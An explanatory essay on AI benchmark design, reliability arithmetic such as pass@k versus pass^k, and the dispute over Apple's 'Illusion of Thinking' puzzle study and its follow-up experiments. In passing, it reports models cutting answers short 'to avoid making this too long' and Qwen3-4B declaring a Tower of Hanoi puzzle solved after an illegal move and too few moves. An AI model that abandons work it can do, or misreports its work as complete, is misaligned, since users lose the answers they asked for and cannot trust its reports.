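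### Why a model can prove theorems and fail easy questions

A search for a proof can fail hundreds of times and still end in success, because a checker discards the failures. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. Over 300 attempts, its chance of at least one valid proof is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Now suppose the same model gets 1% of easy questions wrong. Over 300 questions, its chance of making at least one error is also 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The model looks brilliant in the first case and careless in the second, although it succeeds far more often on the easy questions. Announced proofs resemble pass@k, where one success in many tries is enough, while a user who relies on every answer needs a high pass^k.

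Users also usually have no automatic way to check the model's answer. Lean can reject a faulty proof, but automatically catching a wrong count of the letters in a string requires a program that counts them, and a user with that program doesn't need the model.

A model's ability to prove theorems is also weak evidence that it can do easy tasks. Proving a statement about primes doesn't require it to keep its place while counting 90 identical letters or to see which key in a photograph lies behind another. In people these abilities go together, because anyone who can do research mathematics learned to count first. Models learn them from different data and can be much better at some than others.

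GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 hardest FrontierMath problems and disproved a conjecture that had been open since 1931. Yet on about one family in six in *Humanity's First Exam*, it would be expected to get at least one of 16 easy answers wrong. Most of the points it lost there involved pictures, but it wasn't perfectly reliable on short texts either.

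## Choosing between harder benchmarks and small controlled tests

GPT-6 Astra gets an almost perfect score on FrontierMath but makes a few mistakes on easy questions, so what people conclude about it depends largely on which test they use. When a benchmark saturates, researchers can write harder questions or build small controlled tests like the counting test, and the two approaches have nearly opposite strengths.

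| | Harder benchmark | Controlled probe |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per item | high, since specialists have to write and check each question | close to zero once someone has written the program |
| Risk of wrong keys | high (42% of FrontierMath problems had errors) | low, though the task itself can be faulty |
| Resistance to contamination | good while the questions stay private | good against memorised answers, weak against practice on the same task |
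| Ability to locate the cause of a failure | poor | good, if only one factor varies |
| Room before saturation | one to three years for recent maths tests | large, because the tester can raise the size, unless the model may run code |
| Relevance to real work | fair for research mathematics, uncertain elsewhere | low without separate evidence of a link |

Hard benchmarks leave room for scores to rise in large part because they are new. Deveci and Ataman found 25 benchmarks on which scores were still below their 80% threshold in August 2025. Of these, 15 dated from that year, eight from 2024 and only two from earlier.

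### The case for harder tests

In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Burnham describes the questions in older reasoning benchmarks as text-only, easy to grade, within human experts' ability, and short enough for experts to answer within several hours. By May 2026, models had solved most tests of this kind. Burnham proposes giving up at least one of these four features.

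Tests with pictures can still be cheap to make. Burnham's team bought a piece of IKEA furniture, labelled the parts and asked models which step of the manual each part first appears in. The top models got about 40% right, while people seem to finish the task in well under half an hour. For longer tasks, Burnham suggests writing a C compiler as efficient as the ones programmers use, or playing a series of *Magic: The Gathering* games, because people improve at a card game by playing it many times.

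If testers give up easy grading, they can rely on judges who already assess human work, as when International Mathematical Olympiad judges graded models' solutions in 2025. A model could also try to win a best-paper award or publish a law review article. To test models beyond the level of experts, testers can use open problems and optimisation tasks with no maximum score, such as speeding up a numerical program.

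Burnham acknowledges that all of this takes more time and money. Since then, simply adding pictures has been the least effective way to keep benchmarks difficult. By November the best model answered every question correctly in 90% of the vision families in *Humanity's First Exam*, though those questions were meant to be easy. Open problems have remained more difficult. GPT-6 Astra settled only two of 68 Erdős conjectures in the benchmark run.

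Burnham expects less from trick questions. GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly missed one GSM8K question in May, but people get that question wrong too. Some models recommended walking to a nearby car wash to get a car cleaned. Burnham compares such mistakes to human cognitive biases and says they are getting harder to find. He also suspects that a model that makes one during a longer job will often catch it later.

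### The case for controlled tests

A model may be able to answer a question without the insight a person would need. For example, GPT-5.4 Pro skipped much of the intended work on a FrontierMath problem because it found a 2011 preprint. On this view, only a test that blocks such shortcuts, or varies one factor at a time, can show whether a model's skill extends beyond the questions asked.

Deveci and Ataman find that models that do well on existing benchmarks for a type of reasoning often score much lower when a new one appears. They suggest that some of the apparent ability is specific to the benchmark. But people write new benchmarks to be harder, so scores would drop even if the ability were general. Deveci and Ataman mention this too, and their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

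The word "only" is also too strong. A competition written after a model's release tests whether its skill extends to new questions of the same kind, and a checked proof of an open conjecture can't be a remembered answer. Results from controlled tests don't always generalise either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost count much sooner when section signs replaced commas, so a tester who used one separator would have learned little about how well it counts with the other.

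### *The Illusion of Thinking*

The most disputed probe of recent years came from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, began with the gap between models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, which leaked questions could explain. Nobody can adjust the difficulty of an exam to find out, so the team turned to four puzzles that come in any size:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
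- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

A simulator checked every move. The models included DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on. The team analysed 25 attempts per puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

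Every reasoning model's accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles were large enough. In Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on the smallest puzzles but did worse on medium ones. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left. Even with the solution method in the prompt, they failed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models hadn't developed a general ability to solve problems.

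### Output length, impossible puzzles and small slips

The best-known reply is Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. It argues that long answers didn't fit within the token limit. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for 12 disks takes some 41,000 tokens, and the one for 13 disks takes some 82,000, which is over the limit. But most models failed before nine disks, and the solution for eight takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this gap and suggests that models choose to stop early. One model, for example, wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

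This may explain some unfinished lists, but not illegal moves. According to Shojaee and colleagues, the first error with eight disks came at around move 40 of 255. *BeyondBench* (2025) reports a similar case with seven disks. Qwen3-4B made 22 correct moves, then put a disk on top of a smaller one. At line 63, it wrote that the puzzle was solved, although a solution takes at least 127 moves.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Nearly all the programs worked, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise success rate. The models evidently knew the method. But the puzzle is a standard programming exercise, so, as Shojaee and colleagues reply, the models may have remembered the program.

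The objection about River Crossing is decisive for puzzles with six or more pairs. These have no solution when the boat seats three, yet the Apple team counted every attempt at them as a failure. The mistake shows that generated tests need checking too. The revised paper leaves out these puzzles, along with Tower of Hanoi above 12 disks. It defends the main result by pointing out that models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

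Part of the dramatic collapse follows from arithmetic. DeepSeek-R1 solved eight disks 18.2% of the time. A model that made each move correctly with a probability of 99.33%, independently, would do about equally well, and each further disk would double the number of chances to slip:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no error at 99.33% per move |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
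| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

In 25 attempts at nine disks, such a model would most likely succeed once or not at all, and R1's accuracy did collapse at nine. A small error rate that stays the same at every size can therefore look like a sudden loss of ability.

A constant error rate per move doesn't explain all the results, however. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 without an error with ten disks, but made one before move 50 with 12. Random token sampling doesn't fully explain the errors either. When the Apple team made R1 always choose the most probable token, it did slightly worse and collapsed at eight disks.

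### What the follow-up experiments found

Output length is at most a small part of the explanation, because models still fail when asked for only a few moves at a time. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested this approach with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which still ran into trouble at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working in dialogue did worse, often moving disks back and forth without end. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, let a model make one move at a time and see the result, which didn't delay the collapse either.

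River Crossing gave a different result. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini only on solvable versions, it reliably took 100 pairs across with a four-seat boat. The solution takes 197 crossings, but it repeats a simple routine in which one pair ferries the others over, one pair at a time, so nobody is separated from their own agent. Gemini struggled with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, where few sequences of moves work, so the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty.

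Gemini also had little trouble with two-seat boats, where the models the Apple team tested had failed with three pairs. The revised paper's defence was right about those models but didn't hold for Gemini, a stronger model available the same year.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, then solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using fairly small models without long reasoning. Each call to the model produced a single move from the current position. Software repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes agree, the right move wins with probability

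P = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If a model gets each move right with probability p = 0.99 and there is no voting, the first error would come after about 100 moves on average. If a move must lead by k = 3 votes to be accepted, the chance of completing every move without an error is about 34%, and with k = 4 it is about 99%. Much of the success was due to the software, which split up the task and kept track of the disks. Still, the models could evidently make the individual moves but were not reliable enough to make thousands in a row.

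Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave o4-mini the solution method in the prompt and measured its errors position by position. In Tower of Hanoi, the error rate was at most 8% at every step up to 12 disks. In Checker Jumping, most moves were almost always right, but on larger boards the model got a few wrong more than half the time. On those moves, extra votes only make the wrong answer more likely to win. GPT-5.2 also had such moves, and the hard moves differed between the models, so the puzzle can't be the whole cause.

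Accuracy on the hardest moves improved when the model wrote out eight moves instead of one, presumably because a bad move leads to visible trouble later. Combining this look-ahead with voting let o4-mini solve boards with 13 checkers a side, up from 11. This partly supports Burnham's hope that models will catch their own mistakes in longer work, but it also suggests that they can do so only if they can see a mistake's consequences before committing to it.

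Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated planning from execution. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named words turn by turn and asked for a running total, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had made an error in more than half of its runs. Models working without written reasoning also made more errors after the team planted wrong totals in the conversation. Reasoning models did not, which further supports Burnham.

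The limit also differed greatly between models. In a single turn, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 steps and GPT-5 more than 2,100. However, *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that frontier models still collapse on generated logic circuits that are deep enough, and that letting them write and run code prevents most of this collapse.

The Apple team found a real weakness in the models of early 2025, which couldn't reliably carry out long procedures without tools. But the team described this weakness too broadly, because a Tower of Hanoi score doesn't show whether those models could reason.

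### When a failed test shows a missing skill

The distinction between competence and performance comes from cognitive science. A child may understand a question about numbers and still answer wrongly because the instructions were confusing. Before chatbots became popular, Firestone (2020) applied this distinction in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, arguing that some of machines' strange failures reflect a deep difference in capacity while others are superficial.

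*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, treats the Apple results as very bad news for language models but concedes that many people also make mistakes on Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. Nobody concludes from this that these people can't reason. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging machines against an inflated idea of what humans can do. The Apple study, by Shojaee and colleagues, compared models only with other models, so it doesn't show whether human accuracy would also collapse as the puzzles get harder.

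Firestone's argument could excuse any failure, because a defender can always suppose that the model has the skill and something got in the way. The excuse is useful only if the defender names the obstacle and predicts that performance will recover once someone removes it. The claim about output length failed this test, but the claim about impossible river crossings passed, because Gemini did well on the solvable ones.

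Anyone who suspects that a high score rests on a shortcut should name the shortcut and predict that the score will fall without it. Clever Hans answered correctly until Pfungst blocked his view of the questioner, and BERT's 77% accuracy on an argument comprehension task fell to about chance once the wording no longer gave clues to the answer. A general suspicion that models "only match patterns" can't be tested this way because it doesn't specify what change would lower the score.

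### What 445 benchmark papers left out

Both kinds of test can fail to measure the ability they are named after. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. A typical example is "reasoning", the most common subject. In 61.2% of the papers, the ability had several parts, which a single score doesn't separate.

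Many of the papers lacked comparisons that would help readers interpret the results. Only 32.4% compared models with people, and 31.2% compared the test with a more realistic setting. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 28.5% consisted entirely of artificial ones. The review covers conference papers up to 2024 and leaves out tests that companies published on their own, so newer benchmarks may be better or worse.

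One of its eight recommendations, to find out which other skills a task needs and measure those separately, would have helped in the dispute over the puzzles. For Tower of Hanoi, a tester could first ask the model to copy out a list of 255 moves. A model that can't do so has a problem with long outputs, whatever its skill at the puzzle. Bean and colleagues also recommend analyzing errors, and testers can use a probe and a hard benchmark together for this.

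### Tests that combine the two

A program can generate problems of rising size, so that the test gets harder as models improve and each answer stays easy to check. Sinha and colleagues derive how far a model should get. If it makes each step correctly with probability p, independently, and never repairs a mistake, the length at which its success rate falls to s is

H = ln s / ln p

For s = 50%, this gives:

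| Accuracy per step | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|
| 98% | about 34 steps |
| 99% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | about 693 steps |
| 99.99% | about 6,931 steps |

On a saturated test of single steps, models with 99% and 99.9% accuracy would look almost equal, although the more accurate one could complete tasks ten times as long if accuracy per step stayed constant. In the experiments, accuracy fell as the task went on, so testers have to measure long runs directly instead of estimating their length from a short test.

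Performance on such a family is still weak evidence about practical work unless someone checks the link, and for counting capacity and METR's time horizon there is only a correlation. A more direct approach starts from the practical task. Burnham argues that tests of reasoning remain useful because it isn't clear from a model's failure at a real job why it failed. A tester could find the step where the job first went wrong, then build a small set of problems that varies only that step. The position-by-position error rates for Checker Jumping are a good example to follow, because they narrowed a general failure on large boards to a short list of moves that somebody could study.

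Reports should also give the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts (pass@10) and the chance that it succeeds in all ten (pass^10). R1's success rate on eight disks was 18.2%. If attempts were independent, its pass@10 would be about 87% and its pass^10 less than one in ten million. One team could truthfully write that R1 can solve the puzzle, and another that it can't be trusted to. Reporting both figures would have avoided some of the argument.

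### Ranking models, explaining failures and deciding on deployment

A harder benchmark is better for ranking models, provided it has enough questions and the scores are far from the ceiling. A single controlled test can give a misleading order. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 counted much further than the later Opus 4.8, but that result does not show which model is better at mathematics.

Explaining why a model fails requires small controlled tests. A score of 40% on FrontierMath could result from bad arithmetic, missing knowledge, errors in the answer key or giving up early. The dispute over Tower of Hanoi was noisy, but because other teams could change one condition and run the puzzle again, researchers had ruled out one explanation within a year and traced the errors to particular moves.

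The distinction between performance and competence matters less to someone deciding whether to deploy a model. If the model refuses a request or stops halfway through a list, the customer has no answer, even if the model could have produced one. The relevant test is to run the model several times on a random sample of the actual work, with the same tools and settings that users will have. Probes can then check for specific failures, such as losing count in a long invoice. Few published benchmarks use complete real-world tasks, so most companies will have to assemble this sample themselves.
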